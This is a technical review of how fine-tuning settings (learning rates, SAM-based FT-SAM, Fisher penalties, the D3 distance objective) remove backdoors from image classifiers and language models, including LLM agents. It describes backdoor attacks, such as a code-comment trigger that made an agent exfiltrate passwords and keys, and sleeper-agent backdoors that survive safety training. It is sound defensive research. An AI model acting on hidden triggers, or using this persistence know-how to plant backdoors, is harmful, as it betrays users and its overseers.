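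Minibatch noise makes the weights wander, even around a minimum. In a direction with curvature λ, where the noise in the gradient has variance σ², SGD without momentum eventually spreads out around the minimum with variance

ησ² / [λ(2 − ηλ)]

For λ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the typical distance from the minimum is about 0.002 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.023 at a learning rate of 0.1. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights move furthest from the minimum in directions where the clean loss is flat. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues showed that a clean network learns a trigger mainly by moving in these same directions. In practice, the noise is often weaker in flat directions, and it vanishes in directions where no clean image has any gradient.

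Varying the batch size can help separate the effect of noise from that of the distance the weights move. Smaller batches at the same learning rate and number of steps add noise but little average movement, so they should speed up removal only if noise matters. A second test would compare a few steps at a high rate with many steps at a low rate, keeping the product of rate and steps equal. Both runs should remove about as much of the backdoor if distance matters most, but the high-rate run should remove more if noise or instability does.

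Under all three explanations, fine-tuning can remove the trigger without ruining the network. When the learning rate falls again, minimizing the clean loss moves the weights back towards a good fit on clean images, but nothing trains the network to respond to the trigger again.

### Sha and colleagues' schedule

In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) observed that large learning rates make a network stop responding to the trigger, while small ones preserve its accuracy. They designed a schedule that alternates between the two and called the method super-fine-tuning.

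The learning rate starts at 0.0003, climbs linearly to 0.1 and drops back to 0.0003, repeating this cycle for about ten epochs. It then varies only between 0.0003 and 0.001, which is meant to reduce overfitting. The backdoored models were PreAct-ResNet18 networks that Sha and colleagues had trained with BackdoorBench at a 10% poisoning rate. In the main experiments, the defender had a clean copy of the entire training set (50,000 images for CIFAR-10), while Zhu and colleagues' defender had 2,500 images.

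On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning left the Blended model's attack success rate (ASR) at 97.8% after 100 epochs. The alternating schedule reduced it from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of about 93.7%. Sha and colleagues consider the 8.1% in line with the model's predictions on clean images. That is reasonable if they counted triggered images from the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. If they excluded those images, ordinary errors would produce an ASR of only about 1%. For BadNets, the paper gives final ASRs of 6.9%, 7.3% and 0.9% in different places.

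The improvement depended on having enough data. With 20% of the training set, the schedule still reduced the Blended ASR to 4.4%, but with 10% it left the ASR at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made the method work again. In the example Sha and colleagues give, a Blended model trained on CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. On CIFAR-10, the higher peak reduced the Blended model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

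### Why less data called for a higher peak

With a tenth of the images, each epoch has a tenth of the updates. Sha and colleagues used batches of 256 and set the number of iterations in the schedule to 500. If this means that the learning rate rises for 250 updates and then falls for 250, the ten epochs of large swings contain almost four cycles with the full dataset. With 10% of the data, those epochs contain only 195 updates, so the rate would never reach its peak.

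Adding up the learning rates over those ten epochs gives a rough measure of how far the network could move:

| Share of clean data | Peak rate | Sum of learning rates | ASR of Blended afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 100 | 8.1% (CIFAR-10) |
| 20% | 0.1 | 23 | 4.4% (CIFAR-10) |
| 10% | 0.1 | 8 | 95.4% (CIFAR-10), 98.8% (CIFAR-100) |
| 10% | 0.3 | 23 | 0.4% (CIFAR-100) |

On this reading, tripling the peak rate had the same effect as doubling the data, as the distance explanation predicts. The calculation rests on a guess about the schedule, and it does not rule out instability. Under the same assumptions, the highest rate reached was 0.1 in the first two rows, 0.078 in the third and 0.23 in the last, so removal also succeeded exactly where the rate was highest.

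### The sweep of constant rates

Sha and colleagues also fine-tuned at constant learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. At the lowest rate, the attack success rate stayed high for 100 epochs. At 0.001, fine-tuning removed the backdoor gradually over 100 epochs, and at 0.1 it did so within one. Higher rates also lowered clean accuracy.

These results again fit the explanation based on how far the weights move. Training at 0.001 for 100 epochs and at 0.1 for one epoch gives the same product of learning rate and epochs, and both removed the backdoor. Training at 0.0001 for 100 epochs gives a tenth of that product and did not remove it. Instability is a poor explanation for the slow forgetting at 0.001, where training is stable up to a curvature of about 3,800 if the momentum was 0.9. However, the cause remains uncertain because Sha and colleagues recorded only ASR and clean accuracy, not weight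 movement or curvature, and did not vary the batch size.

The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. According to the training details, the backdoored models were trained at a rate of 0.001, and ordinary fine-tuning is supposed to reuse that rate. If so, the Blended model kept an ASR of 97.8% after 100 epochs at 0.001. But according to the discussion of the sweep, the ASR stays high at the original training rate, and an increase "from 0.0001 to 0.001" is enough to erase the trigger gradually, which implies that the original rate was 0.0001. The conflict would disappear if the gradual forgetting occurred with some attacks and not with Blended, but the text does not state this. The effect of 0.001 is therefore unclear, although the effect of 0.1 is clear either way.

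### The same rate with more to learn

The learning rate matters less when the new data require the network to change substantially. Sha and colleagues tested BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, which are networks that turn images into general-purpose features for other classifiers. They trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, planted a backdoor in it and adapted it to STL10, a different set of photographs. The ASR was 99.8% when they froze the encoder and trained only the classifier on top, but it fell to 12.7% within one epoch when they trained the whole model at the same learning rate of 0.0003.

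The comparison confirms that the weights carrying the backdoor have to change for fine-tuning to erase the trigger. It also shows that a learning rate of 0.0003 can be enough to change them, although these networks differ in several ways from the BackdoorBench classifiers. A new task produces a large loss on clean data, so its gradients are larger and more consistent than those from images the network already fits.

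Sha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 and then adapted them to CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 epochs, and the alternating schedule reduced it to 9.6% in three epochs. Part of the drop may come from replacing the final layer, because the network has to form a new link between the trigger's features and a class.

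A model can retain traces of the backdoor even when its ASR is low after such training. In the example above, fine-tuning reduces a but leaves b at 5. Such remnants may help explain why Sha and colleagues could re-inject a backdoor into purified models faster than into clean ones.

### Erasing the trigger or damaging the network

A high learning rate can also lower the ASR by ruining the network. An experimenter can check for this by fine-tuning a clean network in the same way and measuring how much performance it loses. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports such a control for world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. A second network, the actor, learns to act by training on those predictions. The paper measures the actor's total reward, which is around 950 when everything works and collapses when the trigger appears.

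| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored model: no trigger, then trigger | Clean control: no trigger, then trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952.1, 16.9 | 957.1, 955.2 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811.1, 65.3 | 863.0, 845.6 |
| Full | 0.003 | 647.8, 669.5 | 155.7, 121.0 |
| Low | 0.0001 | 963.6, 48.8 | 957.2, 953.8 |
| Low | 0.001 | 959.2, 120.1 | 890.4, 864.9 |
| Low | 0.003 | 52.0, 59.4 | 50.8, 43.1 |

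Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the backdoor intact. At 0.001 the backdoor still worked, and the clean control lost some of its reward. At 0.003 the trigger no longer made a difference, but with little data neither model could do the task at all. With the full data, the backdoored model kept a reward of about 650 while the clean control fell to 156. There is no obvious reason for a backdoored model to withstand fine-tuning better than a clean one, so results at this rate probably vary widely between runs.

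No learning rate in this sweep removed the trigger without serious damage. Sha and colleagues' classifiers did much better, perhaps because their rate fell after each peak. But their experiment had no clean control, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning itself.

### BERT

Work on BERT first made the effect of the learning rate clear for language models. Users normally fine-tune BERT for a particular task after downloading it, so an attacker who supplies the model needs the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) credit Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) with showing that changing the learning rate or batch size during fine-tuning can remove such a backdoor.

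Li, Song and colleagues then tested this effect on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They planted the backdoors at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ (0.00002) and fine-tuned at rates up to 10⁻⁴. Every backdoor survived fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The backdoors began to weaken at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and by 7 × 10⁻⁵ the ASRs of two earlier attacks, BadNets and RIPPLe, had dropped below 50%. The usual range for fine-tuning BERT is 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, so a user's choice within it could affect whether the backdoor survived. The model no longer learned the task properly at rates above 10⁻⁴.

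Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found the same trend for a different attack on BERT. On three text tasks, the ASR fell markedly as the learning rate rose, though high learning rates could also hurt performance on clean text. The effect was weaker for VGGNet, an image classifier. On one traffic-sign task, high rates reduced its ASR to zero only because the network failed to learn the task.

These rates are much lower than the 0.1 in Sha and colleagues' schedule, but people usually train BERT with Adam or AdamW, whose steps hardly shrink when the gradient does. For a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁴, Adam at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ takes steps half as large as SGD at 0.1 with momentum of 0.9. Small gradients on clean data therefore protect a backdoor less under Adam than under SGD, provided they keep pointing the same way.

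### A recent sweep with weight decay

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, varied both learning rate and weight decay when fine-tuning a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that does its intermediate reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. The table shows the ASR after 25 epochs of fine-tuning on 9,000 clean examples.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Decay of 0.01 | Decay of 0.1 |
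|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in every run, so the lower ASRs do not reflect a general loss of accuracy. The learning rate clearly determined whether the backdoor survived. The role of weight decay is less clear, because a small amount of decay left more of the backdoor than none. Each ASR comes from 100 test inputs, and the gap between 33% and 69% is too wide to be explained by the choice of inputs, but it could easily come from chance differences between training runs.

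Weight decay of 0.1 could plausibly help erase the trigger, because it also shrinks weights that receive no gradient from clean data. If the batch size was 32, as when Parekh planted the backdoor, fine-tuning took about 7,000 updates. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, decay alone would shrink those weights by about 7%. This modest shrinkage may add to the damage that clean gradients do to the backdoor in other weights.

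Parekh planted this backdoor with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the model's weights. It survived clean fine-tuning at that rate and faded at about three times the rate. In Li, Song and colleagues' experiment, the BERT backdoors also survived fine-tuning at the rate used to plant them, but two of the attacks lost most of their effect at 3.5 times that rate. Results from larger models contradict the rule these experiments suggest, that a defender simply has to exceed the attacker's learning rate.

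### Models with billions of parameters

Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoors with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, then fine-tuned all the weights on clean data at the same rate. The trigger, a comment in code, made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. After 3,000 clean updates, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The clean stage had three times as many updates as the planting stage and used new programming tasks, so the models had more opportunity to change.

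A further 3,100 updates on the same data reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%, and another 800 left it at 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to fresh data at the same learning rate, the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. This would be expected if distance matters and familiar examples no longer push the weights in a consistent direction. But the fresh examples were all failed attempts at programming tasks, whereas the original ones were successful, so novelty may not be the only reason for the drop.

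The choice of data also changed the outcome of the main experiment. In an earlier version, where some examples appeared in more than one stage, the same optimizer settings left the ASR at 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion one, compared with 20% and 8% when the stages used separate data. A learning rate that removes most of a backdoor with one dataset may therefore leave half of it with another.

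Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tracked a backdoor through continued pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. Near the end of pretraining, they trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia on five batches of poisoned text, which taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. As the model finished its training on clean text, the attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if the ASR fell ten percentage points between steps 100 and 200, it would take until step 400 to fall another ten.

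That run used a fixed learning rate, about the lowest in Pythia's original schedule. A slow decline is unsurprising with such small steps, and we cannot tell from this run how much faster a higher rate would have worked. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning.

### Surviving reinforcement learning

Some of the best-known evidence that backdoors persist in language models comes from work on safety training. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models from Anthropic's Claude family, and that these backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning. According to Zhan and colleagues, the behaviours that survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, included inserting vulnerabilities into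 code.

Zhan and colleagues put their own models through reinforcement learning after the clean fine-tuning. The attack success rate barely changed: it went from 8% to 7% in one case, stayed at 20% in another, and went from 7% to 8% in a third. This stage had only 150 updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the rate used in the clean fine-tuning.

Both stages used AdamW, so with a steady gradient the clean fine-tuning could move a weight by about 0.15 and the reinforcement learning by less than 0.0001, about a 2,000-fold difference. The backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning simply because the weights hardly moved. A fair test of whether reinforcement learning leaves backdoors intact would move the weights the same distance in both stages.

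### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The model then uses

W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. The learning rate applies to the entries of A and B, so the movement of the full weights also depends on α/r and on the current size of both matrices. If B is close to zero, as it is at the start of normal LoRA training, a change in A has almost no effect. A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in LoRA is therefore not four times as aggressive as 5 × 10⁻⁵ in full fine-tuning.

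The clean fine-tuning baseline in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) trains for only about 65 updates (five epochs on 100 examples in batches of eight) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. It continues to train the adapter that already contains the backdoor, so it updates the backdoored weights directly. If a defender instead adds a new adapter to a fully backdoored model, the backdoored weights stay frozen and the new matrices have to counteract them.

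Two other studies of large models tested methods that use triggered examples. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained away one known backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B and measured several others in the same model. The others weakened more at higher learning rates. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor in Qwen3-8B and then removed it, hoping to erase the original as well. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, but they kept the same learning rate and schedule throughout, so they did not test the effect of either.

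Parekh's sweep gives the most direct recent evidence on learning rate in clean fine-tuning, but its model is less than a twentieth the size of the smallest one Zhan and colleagues tested. Repeating Zhan and colleagues' experiment at several learning rates, with the data and number of updates held fixed and a clean model as a control, would show whether Parekh's result holds in larger models.

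## Removing backdoors by seeking flatter minima

A defender can keep the learning rate low and change the optimizer to steer fine-tuning toward a flat region of the clean loss. FT-SAM does this with an adaptive form of SAM, while Karim and colleagues penalize large gradients. Both methods remove most backdoors from standard image classifiers using a few hundred or a few thousand clean images. However, a method that simply moves the weights away from their starting point does at least as well, so flatness may not be why they work.

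### How FT-SAM updates the weights

Zhu and colleagues start from SAM's objective but measure each shift relative to the size of the weight:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε), taken over all shifts ε with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

L is the loss on the defender's clean images, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, |w₁|, |w₂| and so on. Multiplying by T⁻¹ divides each shift by the size of its weight, so ρ limits relative changes. Standard SAM uses the identity matrix in place of T.

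To find the worst shift, FT-SAM treats the loss near w as a straight slope, as SAM does. If ε = Tu, the constraint is that u has length at most ρ, and the loss rises by (T∇L)·u. This is largest when u points along T∇L. Each update therefore has two steps:

1. Climb: ε = ρT²∇L(w)/‖T∇L(w)‖
2. Descend: w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

For weights (10, 1), gradient (0.1, 0.1) and ρ = 0.1, T∇L is (1, 0.1), with length about 1.005, and T²∇L is (10, 0.1). FT-SAM therefore shifts the weights by about (0.995, 0.010), whereas standard SAM would shift them by (0.071, 0.071). FT-SAM moves the larger weight a hundred times as far as the smaller one, even though their gradients are equal, because the shift grows with the square of the weight. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because trigger neurons tended to have large weight norms in their models.

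Like Wu and Wang's relative perturbations, the scaled shifts avoid the rescaling objection to sharpness, but their radius has a different meaning from standard SAM's. Zhu and colleagues use ρ = 2 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 0.05 for standard SAM. Spread evenly over eleven million weights, a shift of that radius changes each weight by only about 0.06%.

The climb may help with the small clean gradients that hold back vanilla fine-tuning. Because the formula divides by the length of the scaled gradient, the climb uses the full radius however small the gradient is. For example, if the curvature is 50 and a weight is 0.001 from the minimum, the ordinary gradient is 0.05, but after a climb of 0.01 it is 0.55, eleven times as large. The climb still doesn't shift a weight that has no clean gradient. In Zhu and colleagues' Blended model, neurons with higher TAC received larger gradients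 under FT-SAM but not under vanilla fine-tuning.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhu and colleagues used the same amount of clean data, learning rate and number of epochs for FT-SAM as for vanilla fine-tuning. They tested ten attacks, including a second version of BadNets that makes the network assign each triggered image to the class after its true one.

| Attack | ASR, vanilla fine-tuning | ASR, FT-SAM | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after FT-SAM |
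|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 1.70% | 1.63% | 91.82% | 92.21% |
| BadNets, next class | 1.16% | 1.03% | 91.89% | 91.87% |
| Blended | 82.22% | 4.91% | 93.44% | 92.44% |
| Dynamic | 65.85% | 1.07% | 94.03% | 93.76% |
| Label-consistent | 10.76% | 3.52% | 84.55% | 90.72% |
| Low-frequency | 93.89% | 3.81% | 93.01% | 91.07% |
| SIG | 5.74% | 0.80% | 84.49% | 91.16% |
| SSBA | 90.04% | 2.80% | 92.88% | 92.12% |
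| Trojan | 35.50% | 4.12% | 93.47% | 92.75% |
| WaNet | 1.26% | 0.96% | 92.80% | 92.87% |
| Average | 38.81% | 2.47% | 91.24% | 92.10% |

FT-SAM brought every attack success rate (ASR) below 5%. Average accuracy rose only because the label-consistent and SIG models, which started near 84.5%, each gained more than six points. The other eight models lost about half a point on average. The closest competitor, i-BAU, trains the network to resist input changes that act like a trigger. It reduced the average ASR to 5.73% but lowered clean accuracy to 88.19%.

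At a 5% poisoning rate, the average ASR was 3.91% after FT-SAM and 64.24% after vanilla fine-tuning. At 1%, the paper reports 3.21% for FT-SAM, but its vanilla fine-tuning results are identical to those for the 5% models, so the two methods cannot be validly compared at that rate.

Most of FT-SAM's advantage comes from SAM itself. When Zhu and colleagues removed the scaling by weight size and used a radius of 0.5, the average ASR was 4.19%, with a clean accuracy of 91.01%. Scaling made the largest difference for Trojan, where it reduced the ASR from 14.02% to 4.12%, but for Blended the unscaled version did better, with an ASR of 2.44%. They report only one radius for the unscaled version, so a better radius might narrow the gap.

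Pruning the network first made FT-SAM less effective against some attacks. When FT-SAM followed the pruning step of fine-pruning, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 33.76% and the low-frequency attack 17.42%, compared with 3.52% and 3.81% without pruning. Perhaps the backdoor that remained after pruning depended more heavily on neurons that the clean task also needs.

### Other datasets, the radius and the amount of clean data

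On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the average ASR over eight attacks from 89.64% to 1.16%, while vanilla fine-tuning left it at 41.76%. FT-SAM also reduced clean accuracy by 4.17 points, from 56.35% to 52.18%, compared with 0.6 points for vanilla fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used a radius of 8 both here and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, where FT-SAM reduced clean accuracy by only about 0.3 points and left an average ASR of 0.57%.

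Zhu and colleagues also varied the radius from 1 to 8 against four attacks on CIFAR-10. Small radii did not always fully remove the harder backdoors, but a wide range of values worked. They conclude that the exact choice matters little, though their main experiments use 2, 6 or 8 depending on the dataset and network. A defender without the trigger cannot measure ASR, so in practice they have to choose the radius using clean accuracy, which could favour one too small to remove the backdoor.

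FT-SAM needs surprisingly little clean data. The table averages Zhu and colleagues' results over the same ten attacks.

| Clean images | Vanilla ASR | Vanilla clean accuracy | FT-SAM ASR | FT-SAM clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 92.2% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| 2,500 | 38.8% | 91.8% | 2.5% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 48.3% | 91.1% | 2.2% | 90.4% |

With less data, FT-SAM lost clean accuracy but removed the backdoors just as well. It also made fewer updates, because each run lasted 100 epochs. At a batch size of 256, this means about 200 updates with 500 images, compared with 2,000 with 5,000 images. A small number of updates therefore doesn't alone explain why vanilla fine-tuning fails.

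Individual results for vanilla fine-tuning are less reliable than these averages. The Trojan model's ASR was 99.61% with 5,000 images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.70% with 500. The amount of data can hardly explain this pattern, so results probably vary a lot between runs by chance.

### The Fisher-information method

Karim and colleagues believe that backdoored networks are in sharper minima than benign ones, so their method penalizes sharpness directly. In principle, they want to minimize the clean loss plus the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian:

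L(w) + λmax(H)

Computing λmax at every step would take too long, so Karim and colleagues replace it with a quantity that depends only on first derivatives. For each clean image, let g be the gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ggᵀ over the images, and its trace is simply the average squared length of g. The argument for using this trace is

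λmax(H) ≤ Tr(H) ≈ Tr(F)

The paper calls the inequality λmax ≤ trace trivial because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, but it does not mention that the inequality can fail if some eigenvalues are negative. With eigenvalues of 5, 1 and −4, for example, λmax is 5 but the trace is 2. The inequality holds at a true minimum, where no eigenvalues are negative, but the weights may not be at a minimum during fine-tuning. Even where the inequality holds, the bound can be loose, and the trace for the paper's BadNets model was more than eleven times λmax.

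Approximating the curvature by the squared gradient is also least accurate when the network fits the clean images almost perfectly. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score has size 0.01, so its square is 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller than the curvature of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If one label in a hundred were the other class, the average squared gradient would match the curvature, because the rare errors would produce large gradients. But a few hundred images that the network already classifies correctly contain almost no such errors, so the penalty acts mainly on the size of the gradients, which is not quite the same as flatness.

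A second term protects clean accuracy:

R(w) = Σᵢ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

Here w̄ᵢ is the weight's starting value and F̄ᵢ is the corresponding diagonal entry of F, computed once on the clean images before fine-tuning. If F̄ᵢ is 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another, moving the first weight costs a hundred times as much as moving the second by the same amount. The network can therefore change most easily where clean images have little influence. The complete objective is

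L(w) + η_F Tr(F) + ½η_r R(w)

with η_F = 0.001 and η_r = 5 on CIFAR-10.

The fast version, which produced most of the paper's results, decomposes each weight matrix into directions and singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along those directions. It trains only the singular values. For a layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 by 5 filters, it trains 256 values instead of 819,200. The fast version took 20.8 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.7 seconds when Karim and colleagues trained all the weights.

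Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced ASR by an average of 95.86 percentage points and clean accuracy by an average of 2.28 points across 14 attacks. These figures come from the paper's results table; its text swaps them, which would mean that the method left most backdoors intact and eliminated nearly all clean accuracy. The hardest case was the composite attack, which builds a trigger by mixing features of ordinary images and whose ASR fell from 93.20% to 14.60%.

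### How much the flatness penalty contributes

Karim and colleagues tested the two added terms by removing each from the fast version. The table averages their results over eight attacks.

| Version | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before purification | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| Both terms | 1.5% | 89.6% |
| Without the trace penalty | 4.6% | 90.0% |
| Without the accuracy term | 1.4% | 86.9% |

Without the trace penalty, the method still removed about 95 of the 98 percentage points of ASR. The highest remaining ASR among the eight attacks was 6.38%. The penalty improves the result, but most of the reduction comes from training the singular values on clean images. The term that protects clean accuracy has a clearer benefit, preserving about 2.7 points of accuracy with almost no increase in ASR.

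### Two estimates of what FT-SAM costs

Karim and colleagues also tested FT-SAM and reported that it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 4.53 points, twice the drop from their own method. The drop calculated from Zhu and colleagues' figures is only about 0.5 points for the eight attacks whose models started with normal accuracy.

The amount of clean data explains part of the difference. Karim and colleagues used 500 images, while Zhu and colleagues used 2,500 for their main results. With 500 images, Zhu and colleagues' eight models lost about 2.1 points on average. Different implementations could explain some of the rest. Karim and colleagues used a general SAM package with batches of 128 and do not state the radius, so their version may have lacked the scaling by weight size.

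The 4.53-point figure is doubtful. Karim and colleagues' 2023 paper reports the same average loss for a different defence, adversarial weight masking, which reduces the influence of suspicious weights. For four attacks, the ASR and clean accuracy reported for masking are both identical to those reported for FT-SAM in 2024. Clean accuracy alone matches for nine of the thirteen attacks in both tables. Different methods are very unlikely to produce so many identical results, so the 4.53 points should not count as a measurement of FT-SAM until someone repeats the experiment.

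*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2025) provides a more useful check, using backdoored models from BackdoorBench, though it is not fully independent because Wei also worked on FT-SAM. With 2,500 clean images, FT-SAM left an average ASR of 3.91% over seven attacks, compared with 38.86% for vanilla fine-tuning. Among the models that started above 90% accuracy, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.8 points. The Blended model kept an ASR of 11.61%, more than twice Zhu and colleagues' figure, perhaps because the benchmark's Blended trigger is stronger.

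### Comparing optimizers on the last layer

Before the Fisher-information penalty, Karim and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by training only the last layer with natural gradient descent:

w ← w − ηF⁻¹∇L(w)

Multiplying by F⁻¹ makes the steps longer in directions where clean images produce small gradients. For a single weight with a gradient of 0.001 on every clean image, F is 0.000001 and the natural gradient is 1,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD would move the weight by 0.00001 and natural gradient descent by 10. In practice, F has no inverse, because the last layer has 5,120 weights and an average over 500 images gives F at most 500 independent directions. Any implementation needs a correction, such as a small constant added to the diagonal, which also shortens the steps.

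Karim and colleagues compared this method with several optimizers, all training only the last layer. Like Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp divide each gradient by a measure of its past size. The table shows the ASR after purification for models whose ASR started at 100%.

| Optimizer | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 98.27% | 97.29% | 96.25% | 93.58% |
| AdaGrad | 96.54% | 97.43% | 95.52% | 97.37% |
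| RMSProp | 98.33% | 95.41% | 94.87% | 93.50% |
| Adam | 97.68% | 94.79% | 96.74% | 96.90% |
| SAM | 91.08% | 89.25% | 92.15% | 92.24% |
| Natural gradient | 1.86% | 0.38% | 2.64% | 1.17% |
| SGD for 2,500 epochs | 82.34% | 7.13% | 86.18% | 57.13% |

Karim and colleagues attribute the failures to sharp or bad local minima, which they believe are harder for SGD to escape in a shallow network. But when only the last layer changes, the scores are linear in the weights, so the usual classification loss is convex and has no local minima worse than the global minimum where the weights could get stuck. Slow progress along a nearly flat slope is a better explanation. The last row supports it, since the same optimizer removed most of the Blended backdoor and weakened the others when run for 25 times as many epochs.

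The comparison also provides little evidence about which optimizer is best at the same step size. The paper's main text gives a learning rate for natural gradient descent but not for AdaGrad, RMSProp, Adam or SAM, which could have taken much smaller steps.

When Karim and colleagues trained all the layers, the choice between SGD and SAM made little difference. The average ASR over seven attacks was 7.0% with SGD and 5.9% with SAM, and for six of the attacks both optimizers left an ASR below 5%. SAM therefore had little room to improve on SGD in these models, whereas vanilla fine-tuning left much more of the backdoor in Zhu and colleagues' models.

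### Moving away from the starting weights

Wei and colleagues began by asking what happens along a straight line from a backdoored network to the same network after vanilla fine-tuning. If w₀ is the starting point and w₁ the fine-tuned one, each point on the line is

w₀ + t(w₁ − w₀)

They fine-tuned networks backdoored with BadNets, WaNet, Dynamic and SSBA on all the clean images, so that a shortage of data could not explain the results, and measured the losses from t = 0 to t = 2. For every attack except BadNets, the clean loss fell between t = 0 and t = 1 while the poisoned loss stayed low. When they continued past the fine-tuned network (t = 1), the poisoned loss rose substantially and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped, with little harm to the clean loss.

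In Wei and colleagues' measurements, the clean loss barely changed along this line. This suggests that the fine-tuned weights were not stuck, although the paper describes them as "trapped" in a region where both losses are low. If they were trapped, the clean loss would have to rise as they left that region. Vanilla fine-tuning had found a useful direction but stopped too early.

They explain the rise with a local approximation. If the starting point is a minimum of the poisoned loss, with Hessian H_p, then moving by a distance d in a fixed direction raises that loss by about

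½κd²

where κ is the curvature of H_p in that direction. Going twice as far raises the poisoned loss four times as much. This is the same second-order effect that makes a longer gradient step more damaging to a backdoor, except that it ignores the slope of the poisoned loss at the start.

Their defence, D3, makes distance the objective. It looks for weights as far as possible from the starting point while the clean loss L_c stays below a threshold τ:

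minimize −d(w, w₀) + λ max(0, L_c(w) − τ)

λ sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold τ. The main experiments use λ = 10 and τ = 0.1, and this τ corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 for the correct class. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, but d covers only the linear layers, because pushing every layer away could make the network overfit the few clean images.

D3 also keeps the norm of those layers fixed by rescaling the weights to their original norm after each gradient step. Otherwise, the weights could move farther from their old values without changing the network's predictions. For instance, doubling all the weights of a final layer without a bias doubles every score but doesn't change which class scores highest. With the norm fixed, the distance depends only on the angle between the old and new weights.

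The table shows average results for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.91% | 91.04% |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 38.86% | 92.09% |
| FT-SAM | 3.91% | 92.46% |
| D3 | 0.46% | 91.93% |

D3 had a lower ASR than FT-SAM, but its clean accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. It also worked with 2,500 synthetic images from a generative model, leaving ASRs of 1.11% for BadNets, 0.20% for Blended and 0.04% for WaNet. When Wei and colleagues reduced the relative importance of distance by raising λ from 10 to 40, the average ASR for these three attacks rose from 0.34% to 9.40%, and the ASR for Blended rose to 23.36%.

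### Flatness, smaller weights or distance

The evidence that flatness causes backdoor removal is indirect. FT-SAM's objective favours flat regions, but Zhu and colleagues support their explanation with weight norms and gradients, not Hessian measurements. In Karim and colleagues' experiments, curvature and ASR fell together, but ordinary SGD on all layers also lowered both, and their trace penalty accounts for only a small part of the removal. Wu and colleagues found that defended models were generally sharper than undefended ones, so removing a backdoor probably does not require reaching a flatter minimum.

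Smaller weights, rather than flatter minima, could plausibly explain why FT-SAM works, because it reduced weight norms overall and the largest ones most. However, a plain penalty on weight norm is a less reliable defence. It left the Dynamic attack's ASR at about 11% at every useful strength, while FT-SAM reduced it to 1.07%. Against Blended, the penalty achieved its lowest ASR, 1.24%, at γ = 0.01, with a clean accuracy of 89.13%, but at γ = 0.05 clean accuracy fell to 28.44%. D3 is further evidence against the weight-norm explanation because it holds the final layer's norm fixed, but the test is incomplete because the other layers could still shrink.

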